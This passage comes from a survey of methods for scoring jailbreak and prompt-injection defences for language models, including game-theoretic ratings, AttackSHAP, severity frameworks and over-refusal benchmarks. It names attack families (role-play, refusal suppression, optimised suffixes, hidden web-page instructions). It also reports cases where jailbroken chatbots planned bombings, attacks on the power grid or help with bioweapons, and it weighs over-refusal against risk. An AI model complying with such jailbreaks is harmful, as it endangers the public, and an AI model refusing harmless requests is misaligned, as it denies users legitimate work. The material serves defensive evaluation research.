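Choosing a defence at random cuts the chance of success from 80% to 50% for an attacker with one try. The benefit is gone by the fourth try, because the attacker can resend a failed attack and may reach a weaker defence. An attacker with unlimited tries eventually faces all nine pairings of attack and defence instead of three.

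Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. An attacker who kept resubmitting the same image did better against this classifier than against a version that used the same noise every time. The researchers call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

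They also removed the randomness from three defences and attacked them with gradient-based methods. Two were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, originally classified 88% of the attacked images correctly. This fell to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, so a little variation provided most of the benefit.

A provider could instead pick a defence at random for each account and keep it. In the example, the attacker's first try would succeed 50% of the time, and the chance of ever succeeding would stay at 92%. An attacker who could easily open new accounts would soon get around this.

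Frequent updates work in a similar way, because what the attacker learned about the old defence may no longer apply. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that changes how it assembles each prompt, including the markers that separate the developer's instructions from the user's text, and reports that it stops more than 98% of injection attacks. An attacker can't reliably copy a marker that changes every time, but the success rate may be lower against someone who looks for an attack that works with any marker.

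Some attackers do have to commit to an attack before they know which defence they will face. For example, someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't know which company's model will read it. The probability of meeting each defence then depends on how many people use each product. If 60% of users have D1 and 20% have each of the others, A1 is the best attack and succeeds 62% of the time. Testers who want to estimate this risk should weight the defences by use, since the equilibrium weights would give 50%.

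A defence can also respond after the attack arrives. Gluch and colleagues construct a task where a defence can do extra computation on each input and withstand attackers who could beat any fixed model within the same training limits. The task is artificial and the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so the result shows that a late response can help in principle, but not that longer reasoning protects any particular chatbot.

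### Models of the attacker's advantage

Whether the attacker or the defender wins at equilibrium depends largely on what the game allows the defender to do. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the defender in their game responds safely to every prompt at equilibrium. The proof assumes that refusing always scores zero and that unsafe answers score less, so the defender always does better by refusing than by answering unsafely. The researchers used the game to train language models and reduced attack success rates by up to 95%, but they concede that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

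Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, get the opposite result by limiting the defender's effort. Their attacker disguises a forbidden request with a combination of techniques, such as role-play and metaphor. The defender first divides a limited amount of effort among the possible combinations, and the attacker then uses the one with the weakest protection. If protecting against one combination gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

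$$1-\frac{c}{M}\,p_{\max}$$

where $c$ is the defender's total effort, $M$ is the number of combinations, and $p_{\max}$ is the share of attacks that have the most common aim. One unit of effort is enough to block one combination completely for one aim.

Suppose there are ten techniques, every attacker has the same aim, and the defender has five units of effort. If attackers use one technique at a time, they succeed 50% of the time. Combining two techniques gives them 45 options and raises their success rate to 89%, and combining three gives them 120 options and raises it to 96%.

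These figures depend on strong assumptions, which leave out two effects. Training a model to resist one disguise usually gives it some protection against similar ones, and a heavily disguised request may get a less useful answer. Wu and colleagues consider both effects in more general versions of the game. The attacker's advantage also depends on knowing where the defence is weak. Wu and colleagues prove that if the defender can mislead the attacker about this, for example by giving harmless answers that look like successes, the number of combinations no longer matters. In the example above, the attacker's success rate would fall to zero, but only if the deception worked perfectly.

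*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with many rounds, in which an evaluator looks for jailbreaks and a trainer fine-tunes the language model on them. In the simplest version, prompts are points on a circle and each fix also protects the points nearby. If the fixes reach less than a certain distance, the evaluator can keep finding failures at a constant rate for a number of rounds that grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Other settings can produce very different results, so the analysis doesn't show that attackers always stay ahead.

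Their experiments suggest that fixes do tend to be local. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, fine-tuning on adversarial prompts increased refusals mainly for prompts close to the training prompts. To find out whether a fix works more widely, the evaluator therefore has to write new variations of the jailbreak.

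## Other game-theoretic and voting methods

Nash averaging often ties the best defences and gives most attacks no weight. Researchers have proposed several other ways to turn a table of results into ratings. The methods measure different things, so they can rank the same defences differently.

### α-Rank

In the earlier examples, the buyer and the attacker kept switching in response to each other and never settled. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, turn that switching into a score. They ask how much of the time each option would be in use if the players changed one at a time, mostly to something better. For an attack–defence table, the method works like this:

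1. Treat each pairing of one attack with one defence as a state.
2. Pick one change at random, either a new attack against the same defence or a new defence against the same attack.
3. Make the change with a probability that depends on how much the side making it would gain.
4. Repeat indefinitely, and calculate the share of time spent in each state.
5. For each defence, add up the shares of the states that include it. A larger share is better.

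This process is a Markov chain, which means that the next state depends only on the current one. The probability in step 3 comes from evolutionary biology. It is the chance that a new option, which one member of a population of $m$ has adopted, spreads to all the others:

$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha u}}{1-e^{-m\alpha u}}$$

Here $u$ is the gain from the change, meaning a higher attack success rate if the attacker changes or a lower one if the developer does. If $u$ is zero, the probability is $1/m$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the players respond to gains. When $\alpha$ is very large, they adopt every improvement and reject every change for the worse.

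In the cyclic three-by-three table, each of the nine pairings has two improving moves leading out and two leading in. The players therefore spend a ninth of their time on each pairing, and all three defences tie at a third. *α-Rank*, OpenSpiel's guide to its software version of the method, shows the same tie for rock-paper-scissors.

α-Rank can separate defences that the equilibrium rating ties. These are the results for the four models and three attacks in the previous section, with a very large $\alpha$:

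| | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rating (lower is safer) | 44.2% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| α-Rank share of time (higher is better) | 16.3% | 26.4% | 30.3% | 27.0% |

The order among the top three is not very reliable, because at a very large $\alpha$ an improvement of one percentage point counts as much as one of 80 points. In the first two-by-two table, for example, the players cycle through the four pairings, so X and Y each get 50% of the time, although the equilibrium mixture uses Y 80% of the time. With a population of 50, Y's share is about 55% if $\alpha$ is 10 and 63% if $\alpha$ is 1. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend calculating the scores over a range of $\alpha$ values and using one large enough to reflect the limiting case.

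Copies also change the scores. If someone adds a copy of A1 to the cyclic table, the attacker becomes twice as likely to try that attack. The three-way tie becomes 29% for D1, 40% for D2 and 31% for D3.

If the switching always leads to a single stable pair in the table, the players stay there. In the earlier table for P and Q, they settle on P and the stronger attack, so P gets 100% and Q gets 0%. A third defence only slightly worse than P would also get 0%, which makes α-Rank a poor way to choose a second-best option.

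The method's main technical advantage is that it remains practical when there are several players or when one player's gain isn't another's loss. Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute in such games, though not for an ordinary attack–defence table.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging is unaffected by exact copies only in two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* extends this property to games with any number of players and any payoffs. It rates each option by how much a player would lose by always choosing it instead of following a stable joint plan.

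A joint plan draws a combination of choices at random and tells each player what to do, much as traffic lights coordinate drivers. The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by ignoring it and committing in advance to a single option. The rating of an option $b$ is the expected change in the player's payoff from committing to it:

$$\text{rating}(b)=\sum_{c}\sigma(c)\,G(b,c_{\text{others}})-\sum_{c}\sigma(c)\,G(c)$$

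Here $G$ is the player's payoff, $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that the plan draws combination $c$, and $c_{\text{others}}$ is the other players' part of that combination. Ratings are never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

A computer chooses a plan that makes the largest of these changes as low as possible. It fixes the ratings of the options that reach this maximum, then repeats the calculation for the rest. The resulting ratings are unique, even if several plans produce them.

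For P and Q, the stable plan pairs P with the stronger attack, which succeeds 50% of the time. Switching to Q would raise that to 80%, so P's rating is 0 and Q's is −0.30. In any two-player zero-sum game with one equilibrium, these ratings differ from those of Nash averaging only by a constant. They therefore also tie all the defences in the cyclic table, and they add nothing to Nash averaging for a developer who has only an ordinary attack–defence table.

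The method becomes more useful with a third player. *Deviation Ratings* tests it on LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model and receive its score minus the other model's, while a third chooses the task and receives the size of the difference. The third player therefore favours tasks that separate the models, whereas a player rewarded for low scores would choose the hardest ones.

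Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place on data from August 2024. Each was good at something different, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Elo and simple averages put the models in a single order, and their results were almost identical.

Testers could use the same design for attacks, with two players choosing defences and a third choosing the attack that separates them most. This would avoid one weakness of Nash averaging. In the earlier example, X has attack success rates of 5% and 60%, and Y has 10% and 90%. Adding an attack that always succeeds makes them tie under Nash averaging. In the three-player version, X's rating is 0 and Y's is −0.30 with or without the extra attack, because the third player gains nothing from an attack that succeeds equally often against both defences and so chooses the one with the 30-point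 gap.

But a rating of 0 for X could then mislead a buyer who wants to know whether X is safe, since one of the attacks still breaks it every time. The three-player rating compares defences with each other, so it does not measure weaknesses they all share.

### The king and the rebel

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* applies a similar idea to leaderboards where users submit prompts and a judge compares two models' replies. These leaderboards usually use Elo ratings, which anyone can shift by submitting many similar prompts. The paper instead rates models by how well they do on prompts that separate strong models from one another.

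One method treats evaluation as a game between three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model. The king receives a score between −1 and 1, depending on how much a judge prefers the king's reply to the rebel's. The rebel receives the negative of that score, and the prompt player receives its absolute value. If the rebel chooses the same model as the king, the rebel loses one point, which stops both from settling on the same model. A model's rating is the king's expected gain or loss from switching to it at equilibrium.

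Suppose the judge compares two models, M and N, on two prompts, and prefers M on the first and N on the second, so the models tie. If someone submits eight more copies of the second prompt, N wins nine of the ten comparisons and leads by 382 Elo points. The models still tie in the three-player game, as long as the method for choosing an equilibrium treats the nine identical prompts as one.

Meeting that condition takes some work, because such games can have many equilibria. A common way to pick one is to start with every player choosing at random, then gradually remove the randomness. If nine of ten prompts are copies of one another, a uniform start gives the copied prompt 90% of the weight and can lead to a different equilibrium than it would without the copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* therefore introduces "affinity entropy", a measure of how evenly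 a player spreads choices across distinct options. Using it gives each group of identical prompts an equal share at the start.

The researchers tested this on 17 language models and 500 prompts from the arena-hard benchmark. Without any copies, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking. They then added redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. After they added 250, its Elo rank had fallen considerably, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though they report that near-copies changed the rankings gradually.

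Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and a model may prefer its own replies, so the test is poor evidence that Gemini was the best model, though it is still good evidence that copies don't affect the method. A small group of prompts that separated the leading models had most of the influence on the ratings. If a buyer's users mostly send other kinds of prompt, an average over those prompts would be a better guide.

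### Shapley values of attacks

The methods so far rate an attack by how well it succeeds. A developer who collects attacks to train a model may care more about how much each one improves the defence. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call their measure of this improvement AttackSHAP.

The developer takes a set $S$ of attacks, uses them to build a defence, and measures the result, $v(S)$. This could be the share of new attacks that the defence resists, perhaps with a penalty for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones. The rating of attack $i$ is its Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It is the average amount the attack adds to the result when the developer adds the $n$ attacks in a random order:

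$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Suppose attacks A and B are two versions of the same role-play trick, and C uses an unusual encoding. Training on A, B or both improves the defence by 30 points. Adding C always improves it by another 20.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 20 |
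| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Used alone, A and B each look more useful than C, but neither adds anything when the other two are already in use. The Shapley value splits the credit for the role-play attacks equally between A and B, so C ranks first. A third version of the trick would reduce A's and B's values to 10 each.

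Choosing the attacks with the highest Shapley values can still produce a bad set. If C added only 10 points, the values would be 15, 15 and 10. A developer with room for two attacks, choosing by value, would take A and B and gain 30 points, while A and C would give 40. Choosing greedily works better, taking the most useful attack first and then the one that adds most to it.

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether successful attacks are also useful ones. They ranked ten kinds of attack by their success rate against an undefended Llama-3-8B, and again by how well the model did after seeing examples of that attack in its prompt:

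| Attack | Success rate | Rank | Usefulness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

The rank correlation across all ten attacks was only 0.215. But with so few attacks, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. The usefulness scores are also close together, with less than six points between first and seventh place. The experiment shows that a failed attack can be useful for defence, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

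Calculating exact Shapley values for ten attacks would mean building 1,024 defences, one for each possible set of attacks. Zhou and colleagues instead train a small model on some of the sets to predict $v(S)$ for the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B, which they retrained on the attacks, 150 sets were enough to predict the others with an average error of 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. They checked the resulting Shapley estimates only on artificial data, where they knew the right answers.

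On 90 artificial problems with twenty attacks each, choosing the attacks with the highest true Shapley values achieved 61% to 69% of the possible improvement over a random set. Greedy selection achieved at least 83%.

They also chose attacks for a real model, Ministral-3-8B, again by putting examples in its prompt. The score gave 80% of the weight to resisting attacks and 20% to avoiding over-refusal:

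| Selection method | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rate | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Greedy | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Without any defence, the model scored 0.196. The greedy method had an advantage because the researchers used the same score to choose the set and to report the result. A separate test on new attacks would give a fairer comparison. Choosing by success rate also worked fairly well with four attacks, so success rates have some use for this purpose.

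### Letting attacks vote

Voting methods treat each attack as a voter that ranks the defences by its success rate against them, lowest first. Lanctot and colleagues, who criticised Nash averaging, proposed voting methods for evaluating AI agents.

The simplest rule is pairwise majority, which compares two defences by counting the attacks each one resists better, as in the earlier search for cycles. A defence that beats all the others is the natural winner, but the cyclic table doesn't have one.

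Ranked Pairs, a rule devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest result. The tester lists the pairwise wins from largest to smallest and accepts each in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Suppose there are nine attacks, of which four rank the defences as A1 does (D2, D3, D1), three as A2 does (D3, D1, D2) and two as A3 does (D1, D2, D3):

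| Result | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| D3 beats D1 | 7–2 | Accept |
| D2 beats D3 | 6–3 | Accept |
| D1 beats D2 | 5–4 | Reject, because it would complete a cycle |

The final order is D2, D3, D1. In the original three-attack table, all the wins are 2–1, so the order would depend on how the tester broke ties.

Another method, the maximal lottery, gives each defence a probability. The probabilities are the equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each choose a defence, and the player whose defence gets more votes receives the difference. For the nine attacks, the probabilities are 1/3 for D1, 5/9 for D2 and 1/9 for D3. D3 has the lowest probability, although Ranked Pairs puts it second.

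Voting methods can choose badly because they ignore how large each difference is:

| | Defence U | Defence V |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10% | 11% |
| Attack 2 | 10% | 11% |
| Attack 3 | 70% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 10.7% |

U wins by two votes to one, although V is only one point worse against each of the first two attacks and far better against the third. Those one-point differences decide the vote, and they could easily be due to chance.

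Copies of attacks can also change the winner. If someone adds a copy of A1 to the cyclic table, D2 ties with D1 and beats D3 by three votes to one, while D3 beats D1 by the same margin. Ranked Pairs now puts D2 first. The rule protects against copies of defences, apart from complications with ties, so a vendor can't change which product wins by entering it twice. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls this protection one-sided and points out that ignoring duplicate votes would go against the purpose of an election.

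### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule of this kind can have all the properties people might want. Suppose a rule has to turn any possible set of rankings of three or more defences into one complete order, with ties allowed. Arrow's conditions, with attacks as the voters, are:

- If every attack ranks X above Y, the final order does too.
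- The order of X and Y depends only on how each attack ranks those two.
- No single attack always determines the final order.

No rule satisfies all three. Ranked Pairs fails the second. It ranks D2 first and D1 last when all three defences are in the test, but if D3 is removed, D1 beats D2 by five votes to four, even though neither D1 nor D2 has changed.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible table, but some tables still have a natural order. If the defences rank in the same order under every attack, any reasonable rule will give that order.

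Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. The average success rate uses the rates themselves and satisfies similar conditions. A defence with a lower rate under every attack has a lower average, adding a third defence doesn't change the other two averages, and no single attack always decides the order. The worst-case score also satisfies these conditions.

Testers who use either score have to assume that a success rate of 40% means the same thing for every attack. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's problem returns if voters give numerical scores on scales that nobody can compare. If one attack had ten tries and another a thousand, or if each had its own judge, an average would mean little. A voting rule would then be reasonable, provided all the defences faced each attack on equal terms, because it needs only the order of the defences under each attack.

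### Use on published attack results

One search found no published table of language-model attacks and defences that anyone had ranked with α-Rank, deviation ratings, the king-and-rebel game or a voting rule, but one may exist. The α-Rank figures above for four models use part of one published table and are only an illustration.

AttackSHAP comes closest, since Zhou and colleagues designed it for jailbreaks and tested parts of it on real models. But it needs the results of defences built from many sets of attacks, which an attack–defence table doesn't contain. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) also models jailbreaking as a game, but uses the game to describe how stable a model's safety is. For example, it counts safety as fragile if a prompt gets a safe answer but many similar prompts are jailbreaks.

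Researchers use game-theoretic ratings for language models in other settings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used one for the party game Werewolf, where a model's win rate depends partly on the role it gets. They estimated each model's skill in each role separately.

| Method | Input | Cycles | Clones | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-Rank | Payoffs for every combination of choices | Divides time among the options in the cycle | Copies can change the scores | Studying how attackers and developers might keep adapting |
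| Deviation ratings | Payoffs for every combination of choices | Often ties the options | Exact copies have no effect | Grouping the strongest options in games with several players |
| King-and-rebel game | A judge's preferences between replies to each prompt | May tie or separate models, depending on the equilibrium | Exact copies have no effect | Leaderboards where anyone can submit prompts |
| AttackSHAP | Results of defences built from many sets of attacks | Not relevant | Copies share the credit | Understanding which attacks help to improve a defence |
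| Pairwise majority | Each attack's ranking of the defences | Leaves them unresolved | A copied attack adds a vote | Finding cycles, or a defence that beats all others |
| Ranked Pairs | Each attack's ranking of the defences | Ignores the narrowest results | A copied attack adds a vote; a copied defence has little effect | Producing an order when success rates aren't comparable between attacks |
| Maximal lottery | Each attack's ranking of the defences | Gives probabilities instead of an order | A copied attack adds a vote; copies of a defence share its probability | Choosing at random among defences in a cycle |

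## What a single score leaves out and what to report instead

Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against each of two systems, but a successful attack produces an offensive poem from the first and working malware from the second. No averaging, equilibrium or voting method can separate the two systems, because these methods all start from the success rates, which are identical. Even when defences rank in one clear order, testers need other information to judge the risk, such as how much harm a successful attack could cause.

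### What the attacker gains

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the chatbots to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the power grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a plan within 12 hours once the investigators used jailbreaks.

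A test that recorded only whether each chatbot eventually failed would give all four the same score, even though their plans differed in quality. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the grid plans had some flaws and the bombing plans contained no invented details. The GAO gave each chatbot only one of the two tasks, so the difference may come from the task rather than the chatbot.

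An answer also helps an attacker less if they could easily find it elsewhere. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators ask how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm. Suppose two chatbots each answer 10% of forbidden chemistry questions. If one repeats a school textbook and the other solves a problem that had stopped a trained chemist, the second adds far more risk at the same success rate.

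Averages over different kinds of harm have a similar weakness. A system that fails 5% of the time on each of ten subjects has the same average as one that fails 50% of the time on biological weapons and never on the other nine. In practice, the differences between kinds of harm can be large. One model in *Risk Under Pressure* cost about five times as much to break for harassment as for cybercrime.

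FAR.AI's cost score counts only universal jailbreaks, so it leaves out narrow ones that unlock a single dangerous ability. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warns that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that the US government took one seriously enough to put export controls on Claude Fable 5, after Amazon researchers allegedly got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model.

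### Rating jailbreaks by severity

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum compares it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each with a score from 0 to 3:

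| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools or models | Attacks similar to those the model could carry out without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide the model | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
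| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce one rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other components can move the rating.

A jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain is 0. The Forum doesn't treat such a jailbreak as a serious finding, even if it is public and a novice can use it, which would earn the top score on both likelihood components. The rating could rise if the model carried out a better attack than the ones on sale.

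Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, with an example that shows how ratings change over time. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If the model finds it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak is severe. If the model does the same thing today, when every security scanner detects the flaw, the capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring at the lowest level.

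Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to attackers' existing options helps a security team decide what to fix first, but those options change, so ratings from different years are hard to compare. A jailbreak's rating could also fall because a competitor had released an equally capable model without safeguards. The jailbreak would then give attackers little they didn't already have, even though the overall danger had grown.

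The single rating also hides differences between jailbreaks. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 1 for deployment and 1 for discovery, while another scores 3, 1, 1 and 3. Both total 8. The first can help with many kinds of attack but is hard to find, so the developer may have time to design a thorough fix. The second is narrower, but anyone can already find it.

More importantly for comparing models, the framework rates individual jailbreaks, not the models they work on. It has no rule for combining those ratings into a score for a model, so it can't rank a model with one critical jailbreak against a model with twenty low-rated ones. An untested model would have no rated jailbreaks, even if it were easy to attack. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

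### Over-refusal

A developer can always lower the attack success rate by making the system refuse more requests, and a score that measures only attack resistance does not count refusals of harmless requests.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures both how harmful a model's replies are and how often it refuses harmless prompts. It pairs each of 1,010 adversarial prompts, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply would help someone do harm. Three language models answered these questions for each reply, and the reply's risk score was the share of questions to which at least two of them answered yes. The over-refusal score was the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refused.

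In June 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 66.29 and 1.4. A ranking by risk alone would put Claude far ahead and leave out that Claude refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. A company whose staff mostly ask legitimate questions about security or chemistry might choose another model for that reason.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, the leaderboard for the same benchmark, has since added private prompts and more models. These are four of its results:

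| | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |

The first two have almost the same risk score, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts. The same is true of the other two, where Sonnet refuses more than Opus. Opus also refuses harmless prompts about as rarely as Gemini 2.5 Pro but has less than half its risk score, so developers don't have to accept high risk to avoid over-refusal.

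Newer models have brought the lowest risk score on the leaderboard down to 8.24. Meta's Muse Spark (20.22) and Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking mode (20.52) share 22nd place. These risk scores come from single messages that experts wrote in advance, so they don't measure how well the models resist attacks in long conversations or attacks that adapt.

The average risk score also doesn't show how harmful each reply is. A score of 50 could mean that half the replies are fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every reply gives half of what the attacker needs. The second system might be safer if half a set of instructions is useless.

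Developers choose how cautious to make their filters, which partly determines how many attacks and how many legitimate requests the filters block. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that its filters block even though many are benign, and says it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A comparison of two filters therefore partly measures the settings their developers chose. Testers can compare filters more fairly by adjusting both to refuse the same share of legitimate requests and then measuring how many attacks each one stops.

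For some requests, no refusal setting is safe. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark built around chemistry answers that could support either research or harm. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is well protected. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapon information out of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%, and that the CDC, the US public health agency, had also run into blocks.

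### Attacker access and protection outside the model

Attacks in a chat window might succeed 5% of the time against each of two models, one that runs only on its developer's servers and one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* says attackers can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model (one with public parameters). If so, the second model's 5% score covers only users who don't alter the model.

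When testers find a jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can add a filter the same day, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

A chat result is still useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model itself, because its customers can't change the parameters. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says in iAfrica that such a company wants to know the model is reasonably well behaved by default. A government worried about weapons should instead ask what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

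For hosted models, the protection around the model can matter more than the model. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, cites Anthropic's test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which filters on inputs and outputs cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Two companies could deploy the same model, one with those filters and one without, and quote the same leaderboard score for systems that differ nearly twentyfold. (Anthropic ran the test on its own filters, and an adaptive attacker might do better against them.)

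A single score also leaves out what the model has permission to do. Two e-mail assistants might each follow hidden instructions in 5% of tests, but one can only draft replies for its owner to approve, while the other can send messages and delete files by itself. A successful attack on the first usually produces a strange draft, while one on the second could cause a data breach. As Microsoft advises in the Business Standard article, companies should judge an incident by its consequences and require human approval for sensitive actions.

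Some protection works only after the attack succeeds. A provider might review conversations the next day and close the attacker's account, which would limit a long project such as developing malware but not a single harmful answer. A jailbreak test that ends with the reply can't measure this protection. The GAO's test also left out the police, shopkeepers and others who might stop a bomber after the planning stage.

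### Rare failures at large scale

Two systems can both resist every attack in a test and still fail very different numbers of times in use. Suppose attacks succeed once in 1,000 attempts against one system and once in a million against another. In a test of 1,000 attempts, the first system has a 37% chance of showing no successful attacks, and the second almost certainly shows none. If attackers then make ten million attempts a year, about 10,000 succeed against the first system and about ten against the second.

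Testers need about three million attempts without a success to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below one in a million. That many attempts is feasible for some automated attacks, but not for human experts. For the most serious harms, a developer therefore needs evidence besides the success rate, for instance that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or that a second safeguard fails independently of the first.

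Public contests come closer to the necessary scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) at its Arena, where people compete to break models. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, and those who did averaged about 133 successes each, so a typical participant's success rate is a poor guide to a skilled participant's.

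Traffic volume also affects how much over-refusal is worth accepting. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A stricter filter reduces the attack success rate from 2% to 1%, but raises the refusal rate for legitimate requests from 1% to 2%. Each day, it prevents ten successful attacks and wrongly refuses about 100,000 more requests. Few people would accept those extra refusals to prevent ten rude jokes, but more might accept them to prevent ten people from getting help with a deadly weapon.

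### Attacks that testers haven't tried

A system trained on the attacks in a test can score as well on that test as one with a more general defence, but do worse against new attacks.

Even the best current scores may miss weaknesses. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers reports that someone found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Prompt injections succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in only 2.5% of tests on Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the same model in realistic office tasks, and PromptArmor claims that no other known benchmark has done this. The company sells AI security services, and its claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate, but different tests may well find different weaknesses.

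Testers can't measure resistance to attacks that don't exist yet, but they can estimate it by withholding some attack families until the developer has finished the defence, then reporting those results separately. If 2% of attacks from the familiar families succeed, compared with 40% from the withheld ones, the defence probably depends on detecting attacks like those it was developed against.

Defences change as well as attacks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on a biology safety test changed from one day to the next, and attributes this to developers adjusting the safeguards around the models. A result without a test date may describe a system that no longer exists, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

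### Publishing separate results

Gray Swan's tracker takes the opposite approach to a combined score. It publishes its 17 benchmarks separately, and several of them measure things other than resistance to attack. Two of them test safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, using both single messages and conversations. The figures are the chance that one attempt succeeds:

| | Chemical | Biological |
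|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order on biological and chemical misuse, so a buyer comparing them on weapons misuse would lose little by averaging the two columns. But the average would hide that Astra's biological rate is twice its chemical rate, which its developer would want to know.

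The percentages are also low partly because they allow only one attempt. If every request were equally difficult and attempts were independent, Astra's chemical rate would reach 51% after fifty attempts and Neon's 95%. The real rates may be very different, but iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

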